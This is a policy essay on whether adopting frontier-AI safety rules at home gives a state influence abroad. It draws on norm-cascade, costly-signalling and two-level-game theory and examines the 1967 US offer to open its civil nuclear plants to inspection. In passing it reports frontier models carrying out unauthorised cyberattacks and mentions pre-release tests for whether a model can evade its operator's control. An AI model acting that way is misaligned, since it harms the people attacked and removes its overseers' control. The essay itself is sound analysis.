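# Does adopting AI safety standards at home give a state influence over international norms?

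## The claim and how to test it

An AI safety standard is a rule about how companies test, release and monitor powerful AI systems, meant to prevent serious accidents and misuse. Governments have been working on such rules at home and abroad at the same time. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the European Union has passed its AI Act, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, still has no comprehensive federal law on the most advanced models, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the next Congress's effort as unclear. People in Washington and elsewhere therefore keep asking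 whether a state that wants others to accept limits on AI must accept them first.

Many advocates of regulation answer yes, but their claims differ in strength. The strong claim is that a state without rules at home has no influence over rules abroad. David Hickton, a former US attorney who founded a cyber law institute at the University of Pittsburgh, made it in The Hill's *The US must come from behind in the global race* (2023): "Absent robust domestic regulation, U.S. talking points in international fora lack credibility." The weak claim is only that rules at home help. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who was preparing a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, made it in a WYSO interview, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). With protections in place at home, he said, "we can show we're serious about getting a deal".

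Other advocates fall somewhere in between. Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI* (2023) treats domestic regulation as a precursor to more effective leadership, arguing that a country without a comprehensive approach has no model to offer and ends up responding to everyone else's. In TechTarget's *Lack of agreement on AI rules in U.S., EU*, Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center makes the narrower point that it is hard to negotiate before you have made clear which kind of regulation you believe in. A government could satisfy Schaake with a detailed published proposal, whereas Hickton wants actual regulation.

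The strong form also appears in China, as a demand on Washington. Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, a social media account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules work equally on its own model companies, the Associated Press reported. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post about a 2025 workshop paper on Chinese regulation, applies the same reasoning to China. It expresses doubt that American leaders will take Chinese speeches on safety seriously while China's leading developers publish no safety policies, and suggests that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, might help bring the United States back to the table. If both governments reasoned like this, each would wait for the other. Neither statement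 is good evidence of what would persuade either government, because the Chinese account has an obvious interest in seeing American firms restrained and the post is a forecast.

Taken literally, the strong form already has a small counterexample. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The American side had proposed such a mechanism beforehand, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails at home. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. But neither side gives up much by setting up an alert channel, and China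 may have wanted one anyway. The strong form can still be defended if it is limited to norms that restrain someone, and that version is the one worth testing.

### The case against going first

Opponents worry that domestic limits would slow a state's AI development and give it little leverage over other states. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American development and expect China to do likewise (MeriTalk, *Rep. Casar*). In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They think safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, because states cheat when their security is at stake. They add that nobody could check compliance without deep access to models, data and code,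 which competitors are unlikely to grant. Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor, they say, because the components are scarce and hard to move. Ian Bremmer wants global oversight of AI, but in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026) he also calls unilateral regulation ineffective, since startups already use cheap Chinese models widely.

The argument predates the current models. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written around 2023, quoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt making it. *Regulate or Compete?* replied that China had imposed heavy rules on its own technology industry and that the American lead was wide enough to leave time for guardrails. The second point has since weakened, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* puts the lead at a year at most.

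Casar instead replies that Chinese developers currently train their models on American ones, so limits on American firms slow China as well. If he is right, the United States would lose less by going first than Guthrie thinks. Slowing China this way would still not be influence over a norm, because China would lack American models to learn from but would not have accepted any rule.

A government that has already limited its own firms loses leverage because it cannot offer that limit in a negotiation with other states. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses this possibility in the context of climate policy in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). He accepts that holding off at home might make an agreement more likely, but he thinks domestic rules probably spur action abroad, and he admits that this view needs much more justification. A state can keep some leverage by writing its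 law so that it lapses unless rivals follow, but a law that is easy to drop is also weaker evidence of what the state intends.

Sunstein argues more convincingly that many AI rules deal with harm inside the country, such as fraud or threats to property, which a government has reason to prevent whatever China does. Many of these rules would be worth having even if the claim about influence were false.

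### Credibility, bargaining power and other terms

Hickton and his opponents are partly arguing about different things, since he is asking whether other states believe the United States and they are asking what it can get from those states.

*Credibility* is the degree to which other states believe that a state means what it proposes and will stick to it. A premier who calls for AI safety abroad while developers at home publish no safety policies has little credibility. Credibility also depends on whether the state is able to deliver. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both the United States and China need institutions that can evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It finds that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

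*Bargaining power* is the ability to move an agreement towards the terms a state prefers. American export controls on advanced chips are an example, because Washington could offer to loosen them in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, advises against this trade, arguing that a half-hearted concession to another country would not produce real work on safety. A state can have either bargaining power or credibility without the other. Washington might extract a promise this way without persuading anyone in Beijing that it takes AI safety seriously, and a small country with a strict law might be entirely believable but unable to shift any other state's position.

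*Domestic adoption* means that a state binds itself or its own firms by law, executive order or formal policy, whether or not other states do the same. One example is China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. The accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026 does not count because it is voluntary. An *international norm* is an expectation that states share about how they should behave, whether or not it is written in a treaty. An example is the expectation that states without nuclear weapons will not build them.

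*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Current frontier models solve complex problems in many steps on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A *capability holder* is a state that has, or whose firms have, the technology that the norm would restrain. For frontier AI, the obvious examples are the United States and China, which Sheehan describes as the two countries building the most advanced systems.

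### What a safety standard requires

Most proposals for frontier AI start with testing before release, to find out whether a model can do specified dangerous things, such as help someone discover a new pathogen or evade its human operator's control. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). A test does little unless something follows from the result, so some standards also require a published safety policy, in which a company commits in advance to the precautions it will take if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Members of both American parties support bills that would require some kind of risk framework, according to Crowell & Moring's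 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell a regulator when prevention fails, for example when one of its models has broken into somebody else's computer system. In an outside audit, independent experts check whether a company has done what it said it would. The experts' access varies widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside each lab with continuing access while a model is in training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, The Indian Express notes, but China's current rules give no outside evaluator a lasting role inside a lab during development.

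These details matter for influence abroad because a foreign government can read a published policy or audit report. If the tests are confidential, it has to rely on what the company or the regulator says about them.

### Why the claim is hard to test

If a domestic rule changed what other states did, they would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the usual substitute is to look at what happened after a state adopted a rule. This can mislead in several ways.

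Governments that adopt AI safety standards at home often want an international treaty anyway. In a speech in Washington in September 2026, Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said he was doing all he could to get Trump and Xi to negotiate an AI treaty (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). If he got both the law and the treaty, the people behind the law would also have pushed the diplomacy, and the treaty might be due entirely to the diplomacy. Comparing states that adopt rules with states that do not would therefore credit the law with the effects of the government's support for a treaty.

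States may also adopt similar measures at the same time because they are responding to a common shock. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American authorities using export controls to decide who may have access to the strongest American models, while China moves towards closing its most capable models and restricting them to approved users. MacCarthy attributes both moves to each government's fear that the other will use such models to attack its networks, though a timeline alone would make them look like imitation. Sheehan expects the same pattern for safety measures generally, with each country acting because it thinks its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. If states with the most capable AI do behave this way, much apparent influence will turn out to be coincidence.

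Casar cites the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, and Sanders cites Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. People remember these cases because they ended in agreement. Politicians seldom mention pledges that no other country followed, so the familiar precedents make leading by example seem to work more often than it does. Sanders's precedent also isn't an example of going first. In his account, two leaders saw a shared danger and reached an agreement. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can agree, but it leaves open whether either leader had to bind himself beforehand. The sceptics are selective too, since McBride and Thierer assert that threatened states cheat on their commitments but don't count the commitments that states have kept.

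### Five questions for every case

Eight cases, from the inspection of American nuclear plants in the 1960s to the AI laws of the 2020s, are too few to give a success rate, but they can still distinguish between the rival claims. If a state won real restraint abroad while accepting none at home, that would be evidence against the strong form. The weak form needs at least one case in which other governments acted because a state adopted standards at home. The opponents' view would be stronger if states that held back got better terms, or if those that went first simply fell behind. The same five questions apply to each case.

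1. What did the state adopt, and what did it cost? Giving up something that nobody planned to use tells other governments little. They learn more from a costly signal, an action that a state with other intentions would find too expensive.
2. Who moved afterwards, and when? A government that had drafted its own rule before the adoption did not get the idea from it. Very late movers may be responding to the crowd, in what scholars call a norm cascade, more than to the state that began it.
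3. Do records show that the adoption moved them? The best evidence is a document in which another state's officials give the adoption as a reason for their decision. The adopting government's own account is worth less, since it has every reason to claim the credit.
4. Did rival capability holders comply? States without the technology give up little when they sign. What counts is the conduct of those that could have gone on.
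5. What else could explain the result? Candidates include a shared scare, pressure or payment from a powerful state, and plain self-interest, as well as a treaty campaign that would have gone ahead without any law at home.

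## How a rule adopted at home can change what other states do

Scholars of international relations have described several ways that one state's rule can influence other states. Some depend on other states believing the leader, meaning the state that adopts the rule first, and some don't. To find evidence of influence, a researcher has to know how it is supposed to work, because different kinds of influence leave different evidence. For example, a government that copies a foreign law because it admires the law leaves different evidence from one that copies it to keep selling to the country that passed it.

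### Persuasion and imitation

Other governments may come to think that the rule is right, or at least normal. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe this as a life cycle with three stages. A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, who promote a standard before most others accept it, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. If enough states do, a norm cascade follows, in which other governments adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

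Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. It took from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote. Before 1930, no country did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, including some without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland acted first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. This is somewhat encouraging for small states with strict AI laws, since it suggests that a country can help start a norm without being able to impose it on others.

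Finnemore and Sikkink suggest from cases like this that a norm rarely begins to spread rapidly, or "cascade", before about a third of states have adopted it. They call the hypothesis tentative and acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why this tipping point occurs. The landmine ban also fits the hypothesis. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December.

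It also matters which states adopt a norm. Some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the ban. France and Britain both produced them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped to set off the rush of states to join. South Africa was influential for a different reason, its moral stature under Nelson Mandela. The United States refused to join and the norm still spread, so a norm can spread without one critical state. For frontier AI, counting the states that adopt a rule could be badly misleading, because a third of the world's governments could ban a kind of model that none of their companies can build.

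Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance campaign was powerful, and many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed to reach one.

If persuasion leads a country to adopt a law like one passed abroad, ministers and campaigners should cite the foreign law in debates as a reason for passing their own. Governments that refused to adopt such a law would start to explain why, as American officials did when they justified keeping landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations as evidence that the norm existed, since otherwise the officials would have had nothing to justify.

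States also change what they copy. In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) criticises much of the early research for treating the spread of norms as outsiders teaching locals. He instead proposes *localisation*, in which local actors rework a foreign idea to fit their own beliefs and practices. They often borrow the idea because it strengthens institutions they already have.

His evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two proposals from outside the region in the 1990s. One was "cooperative security", adapted from an idea that originated in Cold War Europe. ASEAN adopted it, formalized security talks among its members and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal, to loosen the principle that members stay out of each other's internal affairs, failed and produced only some weak policy instruments.

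Localisation, in which states adapt a borrowed rule to local conditions, makes it harder to tell whether the rule has spread. Two countries might both require a "safety assessment" of AI models, but one might test whether the models help with biological weapons while the other checks their political content. Someone counting laws by their titles would wrongly conclude that the two countries share a norm. It is better to check whether the borrowed version keeps the original rule's restrictions.

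### Costly signals

A government can also use its own rule as a costly signal of its intentions. A promise alone proves little, because a state that wants its rivals to slow down has good reason to promise that it will slow down too.

Researchers have studied such signals largely in threats of war, and for two decades they recognised two kinds, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) showed that there are four, based on two binary distinctions: when the state bears the cost, and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave examples of each from AI policy.

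| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Public commitments to test AI models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing and registration of AI algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for chips in data centres |
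| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, at least partly, depending on what it does later | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily; alternative design principles for AI systems |

Real measures usually mix these kinds. Quek notes that if a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. CSET lists licensing under sunk costs, yet most of the cost of a licensing law comes after it passes, when firms have to comply and the regulator needs a budget every year. A later government can end those costs by repealing the law. Quek recognises that some installment costs have this weakness and thinks they may need support from a tied-hands commitment, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

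Quek tested all four kinds of signal in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war with Country Z over territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each saw one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at the high cost, while reducible costs did so even at the low cost.

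These results may not show that an AI rule requiring little sacrifice would be a weak signal, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat, while an AI rule would have to convince officials that an offer of restraint is genuine. Quek cites other research in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, but that research doesn't address the difference between threats and offers of restraint.

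Offers of restraint seem harder to make believable than threats. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares threats with reassurance, the attempt to convince another state that one's goals are compatible with its own. A government that means its threat can stake its reputation on it and lose nothing, because it never backs down. Most reassuring signals have a downside even for a sincere state. A peaceful state that cuts its forces or accepts an arms agreement favouring the other side becomes more vulnerable, perhaps to a third country outside the bargain.

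Public promises may also be less binding when they commit a government to accommodating a rival. Voters are less likely to punish a politician for getting tougher with a rival than for backing down. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or did not punish them at all. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment that found public promises could make assurances credible.

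Other states may also be unsure which issue led a government to adopt a cooperative AI rule. A law on testing models for fraud and discrimination may simply be meant to protect consumers, so rivals would learn little from it about whether the government would honour a treaty on superintelligence.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much work a signal has to do. A leader proposes a treaty on AI, and another state has to decide whether to join. If the leader is sincere, the other state gains 4 by joining. If the leader is insincere and plans to cheat, the other state loses 6. Staying out is worth 0. Writing p for the probability that the leader is sincere, the other state joins if

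4p − 6(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.6.

It begins by thinking sincerity 40% likely, so it stays out.

Now suppose the leader adopts the proposed rule at home, and the other state knows that sincere leaders do this 90% of the time and insincere ones 30%. Out of 100 possible leaders, 40 are sincere, and 36 of those adopt the rule. The other 60 are insincere, and 18 of those adopt it. Sincere leaders therefore make up 36 of the 54 adopters, or 67%, and the other state joins. If both kinds adopted the rule equally often, sincere leaders would still make up 40% of adopters, and adoption would not change the other state's decision. With these payoffs, the other state joins only if sincere leaders are more than 2.25 times as likely to adopt the rule as insincere ones.

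With the same numbers, only 4 of the 46 leaders without a rule are sincere, so if a leader does not adopt one, the other state's belief that it is sincere falls to 9%. This is the best case for the strong claim.

But this depends on nearly all sincere leaders adopting the rule. If it is burdensome for them too, as Yoder would expect, perhaps only 30% of them adopt it, along with 10% of insincere leaders. Adopting the rule then raises the belief that a leader is sincere to 67%, as before, but failing to adopt it lowers that belief only to 34%. So adopting a rule can be good evidence of sincerity even when failing to adopt it is poor evidence of insincerity, which favours the weak claim over the strong one.

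The more a rule burdens an insincere leader, the less often that leader will adopt it. An outside auditor is a nuisance to a government that is keeping its promises, but could ruin one that is running a forbidden project. Suppose the treaty is worth 5 to the leader, and the rule's burden is 2 for a sincere leader and 6 for an insincere one. If adoption brings the treaty about, a sincere leader gains 3 overall, while an insincere one would lose 1. Only sincere leaders adopt, so the other state can be sure that a leader who adopts is sincere. If the burden on an insincere leader is only 3, that leader would gain 2 and would want to adopt as well. The other state would again be only 40% sure that the leader is sincere and would stay out, and a sincere leader would bear the burden of the rule without getting the treaty.

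The example assumes that both kinds of leader value the treaty equally. Patell and Guest doubt this in the extreme case they study, in which the United States might become able to threaten its rivals' survival with AI and wants to convince them that it won't. An aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one does, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. In the invented example, an insincere leader who valued the treaty at 7 would adopt the rule even at a cost of 6.

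They find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, though the sum might have to be enormous. They also point out that standard models of signalling assume a state's intentions stay fixed, but governments change. A rival that trusts one president still has to guess about the next, and it has more reason for doubt if it expects the United States to become much stronger.

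If signalling explains a case, rules that required large sacrifices from the leader should have influenced other states more than rules that required small ones. Those states' internal assessments should also show that they changed their minds about the leader, whatever they thought of the rule. Diplomats' speeches are weak evidence of this because diplomats routinely praise each other's good faith.

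### Bargaining

A domestic rule also changes what a government can accept in a negotiation. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one table and with their own legislators, ministries and interest groups at another, and an agreement has to satisfy both. He called the range of agreements that would win approval at home the *win-set*. A wide win-set makes a deal easier to reach, but it also makes it easier for other states to extract concessions.

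A domestic law shifts the win-set, the range of treaties that could win ratification at home. If Congress had already made companies test their models before release, those companies would be paying for the tests anyway and would have less reason to fight a treaty that required them. The law's supporters would oppose a treaty with weaker terms, so American negotiators could truthfully tell their counterparts that they had little room to accept less. Patell and Guest quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the general paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ..."

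Opponents worry that adopting a rule at home gives up leverage, which would make other states less likely to follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would gain 3 from American restraint and lose 2 by matching it. If the United States offers restraint only in exchange for the same, China comes out 1 ahead by agreeing. But if American law already requires restraint, China gets the 3 regardless and would only lose 2 by matching it.

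Both arguments can be right, because they concern different commitments. Schelling's negotiator has made it hard for himself to accept a bad deal. A state that regulates its own firms has committed itself to act whether or not there is a deal, and this by itself gives other states no reason to change what they do. A government can try to combine the two by adopting a modest rule now and promising a stricter one if others follow. The European Union did this in 2007, when it committed itself to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020 and offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. This left it something to trade, but it never judged that the others had done enough, and the target stayed at 20%.

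How much leverage a state loses by going first also depends on whether its rival wanted the restraint. A government that fears American AI might make concessions in exchange for limits on it, but one that expects to overtake the United States anyway might offer nothing, in which case Washington gives up very little leverage by acting early.

Negotiating records can help separate these effects. If early adoption reduced the leader's leverage, the other side would have asked for that restraint beforehand and stopped offering anything in return afterwards. If adoption strengthened the leader's negotiating position, the other side's proposals would have moved towards the terms of the domestic law.

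### Market access and supply conditions

A state with a large market can spread some of its rules abroad whether or not others think it is sincere. It can keep out products that do not meet its standard, and foreign firms comply to keep their customers. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a 1990 American law began to phase in double hulls for oil tankers operating in the country's waters. Owners had to plan for double hulls wherever their ships were registered, because American ports would turn away tankers that did not comply. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a similar standard for new tankers worldwide. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, works partly in the same way.

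World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a country to treat imported goods worse than its own. A government that wants to require a safety feature from foreign manufacturers therefore usually has to require it from domestic ones too, though there are exceptions, including one for national security.

A supplier can also apply pressure by selling a technology only to buyers who accept conditions on its use, even if it doesn't accept those conditions itself. The United States, for instance, could in principle require foreign buyers of its advanced chips to run safety tests that it does not require at home. That would be influence without domestic adoption, and if it led to a lasting norm, it would count against the strong claim.

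Both methods depend on having something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A Chinese developer that sells mainly in China would lose little if the American market closed to it, and suppliers lose influence when buyers find another source.

When foreign companies follow a rule to keep access to a market, its effect depends on trade. Exporters change first, their governments follow later or not at all, and firms with no sales in the regulating country carry on as before. A company may even make a safer product for export and keep selling the old one at home. The rule has then changed what a foreign company does without creating an expectation among states about what they should do.

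### Firms that want their rivals bound

Companies that have to follow a rule at home often want their foreign competitors to follow it too, and they may lobby their government to bring that about. The classic example is foreign bribery. In the 1970s, investigations that grew out of the Watergate scandal led more than 400 American companies to admit to questionable payments. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. Most other governments did not follow, and several European countries still let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

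American companies complained that they were losing contracts, and many of them would have been satisfied with a weaker law. In 1988 Congress narrowed parts of it. It also called on the president to seek an agreement that would bind foreign competitors, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In December 1997 the OECD's members and several other states signed a convention that obliges them to make foreign bribery a crime and to review one another's enforcement.

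The convention was a success for the state that went first, but it took twenty years, and much else had changed by then. The Cold War was over, corruption scandals had shaken several European governments, and Transparency International had been campaigning since 1993. The Clinton administration had also pressed hard for an agreement. The 1977 law clearly gave American companies a reason to want a treaty, but it is harder to show that it gave the German or Japanese government a reason to sign one.

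Complaints about competition can also weaken a rule. In February 2025 Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department issued narrower guidelines that June, and enforcement resumed with priority given to cases involving drug cartels, harm to American companies or national security.

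In March, while the pause was in force, Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint taskforce of anti-corruption prosecutors. By then they had their own laws and prosecutors and could continue without the American example. This is roughly what one would expect if the norm had become established, although only three countries were involved and the announcement doesn't show that the taskforce will secure convictions.

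An AI developer that must submit its models for testing at home might ask its government to seek the same tests for Chinese developers, or it might ask for the law's repeal. Lobbying records and testimony to legislators would show which it chose. Before crediting the domestic law with any later treaty, one would also want evidence that firms started asking for the treaty after the law bound them.

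### The cost of hypocrisy

A state that asks others for restraint it does not practise invites charges of hypocrisy. CSET warns that the United States could face such charges if it promotes "democratic AI" (AI designed and used with respect for human rights and privacy) abroad. If these charges do real damage, a domestic rule has some value even if nobody abroad admires it, because it deprives critics of an argument.

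Experiments have tested only part of this. Wilfred Chow, who studies public opinion and foreign policy, and a colleague examined whataboutism, the tactic of answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own record. They ran two survey experiments, one with 2,452 American adults in 2021 and one with 3,200 in 2022. Whataboutism significantly reduced respondents' support for criticising and penalising the foreign country. To the researchers' surprise, it worked as well when it came from an unfriendly country as from a friendly one, and replies from American officials did not cancel the effect. It was less effective when the American misdeed was long past or of a different kind from the one being criticised.

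These results show that a charge of hypocrisy can weaken a government's support among its own citizens, which might make sanctions harder to sustain, but not that it makes foreign governments less willing to accept a norm. Chow's co-author said in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* that the two had wanted to survey American political elites but could not afford to. Such a survey would still have left out the foreign officials whom the United States is trying to persuade. The finding about old misdeeds suggests that a state can eventually escape the charge of hypocrisy by changing its conduct.

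In a real dispute, how a state responds once the leader has dealt with its complaint can help show whether the complaint was sincere. The Chinese social media account, for example, wanted Washington to regulate its own companies before any substantive talks. If Washington passed such rules and Beijing then began to negotiate over limits on its own developers, that would be some evidence that hypocrisy had been an obstacle. If Beijing found a new reason to wait, the complaint was probably a pretext.

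## The United States opens its civil nuclear plants to inspection, 1967

West Germany accused the United States of a double standard in 1967, and the United States responded by changing its own policy, so it is possible to see how West Germany reacted. The two countries were arguing over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet diplomats were drafting together in Geneva. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Article III was to provide for safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would visit civil plants in states without nuclear weapons, but not those in the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain.

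This case is the closest historical match to the claim that adopting AI safety standards at home gives a state influence over international norms. The United States, a leader in the nuclear field, wanted other countries to accept checks on a valuable civilian technology and offered to accept similar checks itself.

Much of the evidence comes from an internal history that the U.S. Department of State has since declassified. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American work on the treaty, compiled it at the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The White House had asked for an objective account that included disagreements with other departments. The agency badly wanted the treaty, so its judgements about who was being unreasonable deserve some caution. But it also quoted letters from allies and recorded its own disappointments.

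### What the allies objected to

West Germany, Italy and Japan had nuclear industries that competed with American firms. Their governments feared that inspections would slow their industries' work and expose trade secrets, while American companies went uninspected. West German officials also worried that communist countries might use the inspections for espionage. The Japanese told a visiting American team that they had no intention of having nuclear weapons, but that it would be "completely unbearable" if the treaty obstructed their research and development. An Italian official said that Italy's constitution barred the country from accepting treaty obligations without an adequate return.

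Governments also quarrelled over who would do the inspecting. Euratom, the nuclear organisation of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, already inspected its members' plants. The Germans and Italians did not want the IAEA to repeat the work. They also feared that if Euratom broke up, France, which had its own weapons and would not sign the treaty, might escape all inspection. Soviet diplomats dismissed Euratom's checks as "self-inspection" by members of NATO.

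An American offer to accept inspection could address the complaint about unequal treatment, but not the one about Euratom. That difference makes it easier to tell which complaint mattered more.

### From a memorandum to a speech

In early March 1967 Adrian Fisher sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk his *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, with a draft for the president attached. The draft proposed telling the allies, at a suitable moment, that the United States was considering inviting the IAEA to inspect its civil nuclear plants on a broad scale. This would help overcome fears that inspection would hinder civil nuclear programmes and lead to industrial espionage. Early consultations in Congress had gone well.

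The offer was therefore clearly meant from the start as an inducement, not as a moral example, and it was one of several. The draft suggested telling the West Germans that Washington would discuss a guaranteed supply of nuclear fuel and would work out a veto for them over the use of American nuclear weapons on their soil. It described these as possible "strong inducements" for German support.

The allies knew about the offer months before the public did. In September 1967 Canada told NATO that it would reconsider its objection to unequal inspections if the United States and Britain publicly committed to accepting inspection of their own peaceful nuclear activities. This is the best single piece of evidence for the weak claim, because a government made American adoption a condition for reconsidering its position. Canada was an easier case than West Germany, though, since it did not belong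 to Euratom.

In October Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, wrote to Rusk that his government had first given up its demand that inspection cover every country, and then its demand that the treaty guarantee equal treatment in civil uses. Because the Soviet Union would not accept inspection, West Germany would settle for an arrangement in which the United States and Britain accepted it voluntarily and France remained under Euratom's controls. He still refused to have both Euratom and the IAEA carry out full inspections. The Italian representative at NATO said that month that the Anglo-American offer did not satisfy his government.

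Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. The IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, public and private, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, the offer covered more than 80 reactors and reportedly left out six, all in military establishments. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, made a similar offer two days later.

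Officials in Washington told reporters that the United States had never publicly made such an offer before. The offer was a smaller step than this suggests, because the IAEA had been inspecting a few American reactors since earlier in the decade, including a power station in Massachusetts. American officials had already told the Japanese that their experience with these inspections had been quite satisfactory.

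The United States gave up little by making the offer. Johnson kept every weapon and every plant that made material for weapons. His offer also applied only once inspections under the treaty had begun elsewhere so, strictly speaking, the United States promised to follow other countries in accepting inspection rather than go first.

The offer also signaled little about American intentions. The United States was openly building nuclear weapons, so inspections at a power station in Massachusetts could not reassure anyone about that. But the offer could subject American companies to roughly the same burden as their German and Japanese competitors, which did not require a great sacrifice.

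### How the allies responded

The first reactions were warm. Giuseppe Saragat, the Italian president, welcomed the speech at once, and Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, sent Johnson a friendly letter. He later indicated that the letter replaced a paper his government had sent in November, which Fisher had read as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries altogether. This is some evidence that the speech softened the German position, but Kiesinger was also pleased about a separate American concession on how long the treaty would last, which may have contributed.

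The warm response to the speech did not produce an agreement. Fisher had hoped the speech would help at a NATO meeting on 6 December, where the allies were to choose between three versions of Article III. West Germany preferred one of them but wanted further assurances, including that inspections be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory". Italy could not support any of them. The deadlock was bad enough that senior State Department officials proposed replacing Article III with a statement that inspections were desirable.

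The first sentence remained in dispute. The American draft of 2 November said that each state would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA". Under this wording, Euratom could negotiate for its members and keep its own inspectors, with the IAEA checking their work. The Soviet side wanted the treaty to state clearly that the IAEA would run a single safeguards system. The British thought the two sides were very close to agreement.

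The Soviet Union gave way in January 1968, when its negotiator accepted the November draft in return for a formal American statement that the IAEA would be able to satisfy itself that no material was going to weapons. On 18 January the two governments presented identical drafts with a complete Article III. American officials thought the Soviets had given way because they wanted the treaty, saw that delay was endangering it and had concluded that they would gain nothing by arguing further against a firm Western position. The officials did not cite Johnson's offer as a reason.

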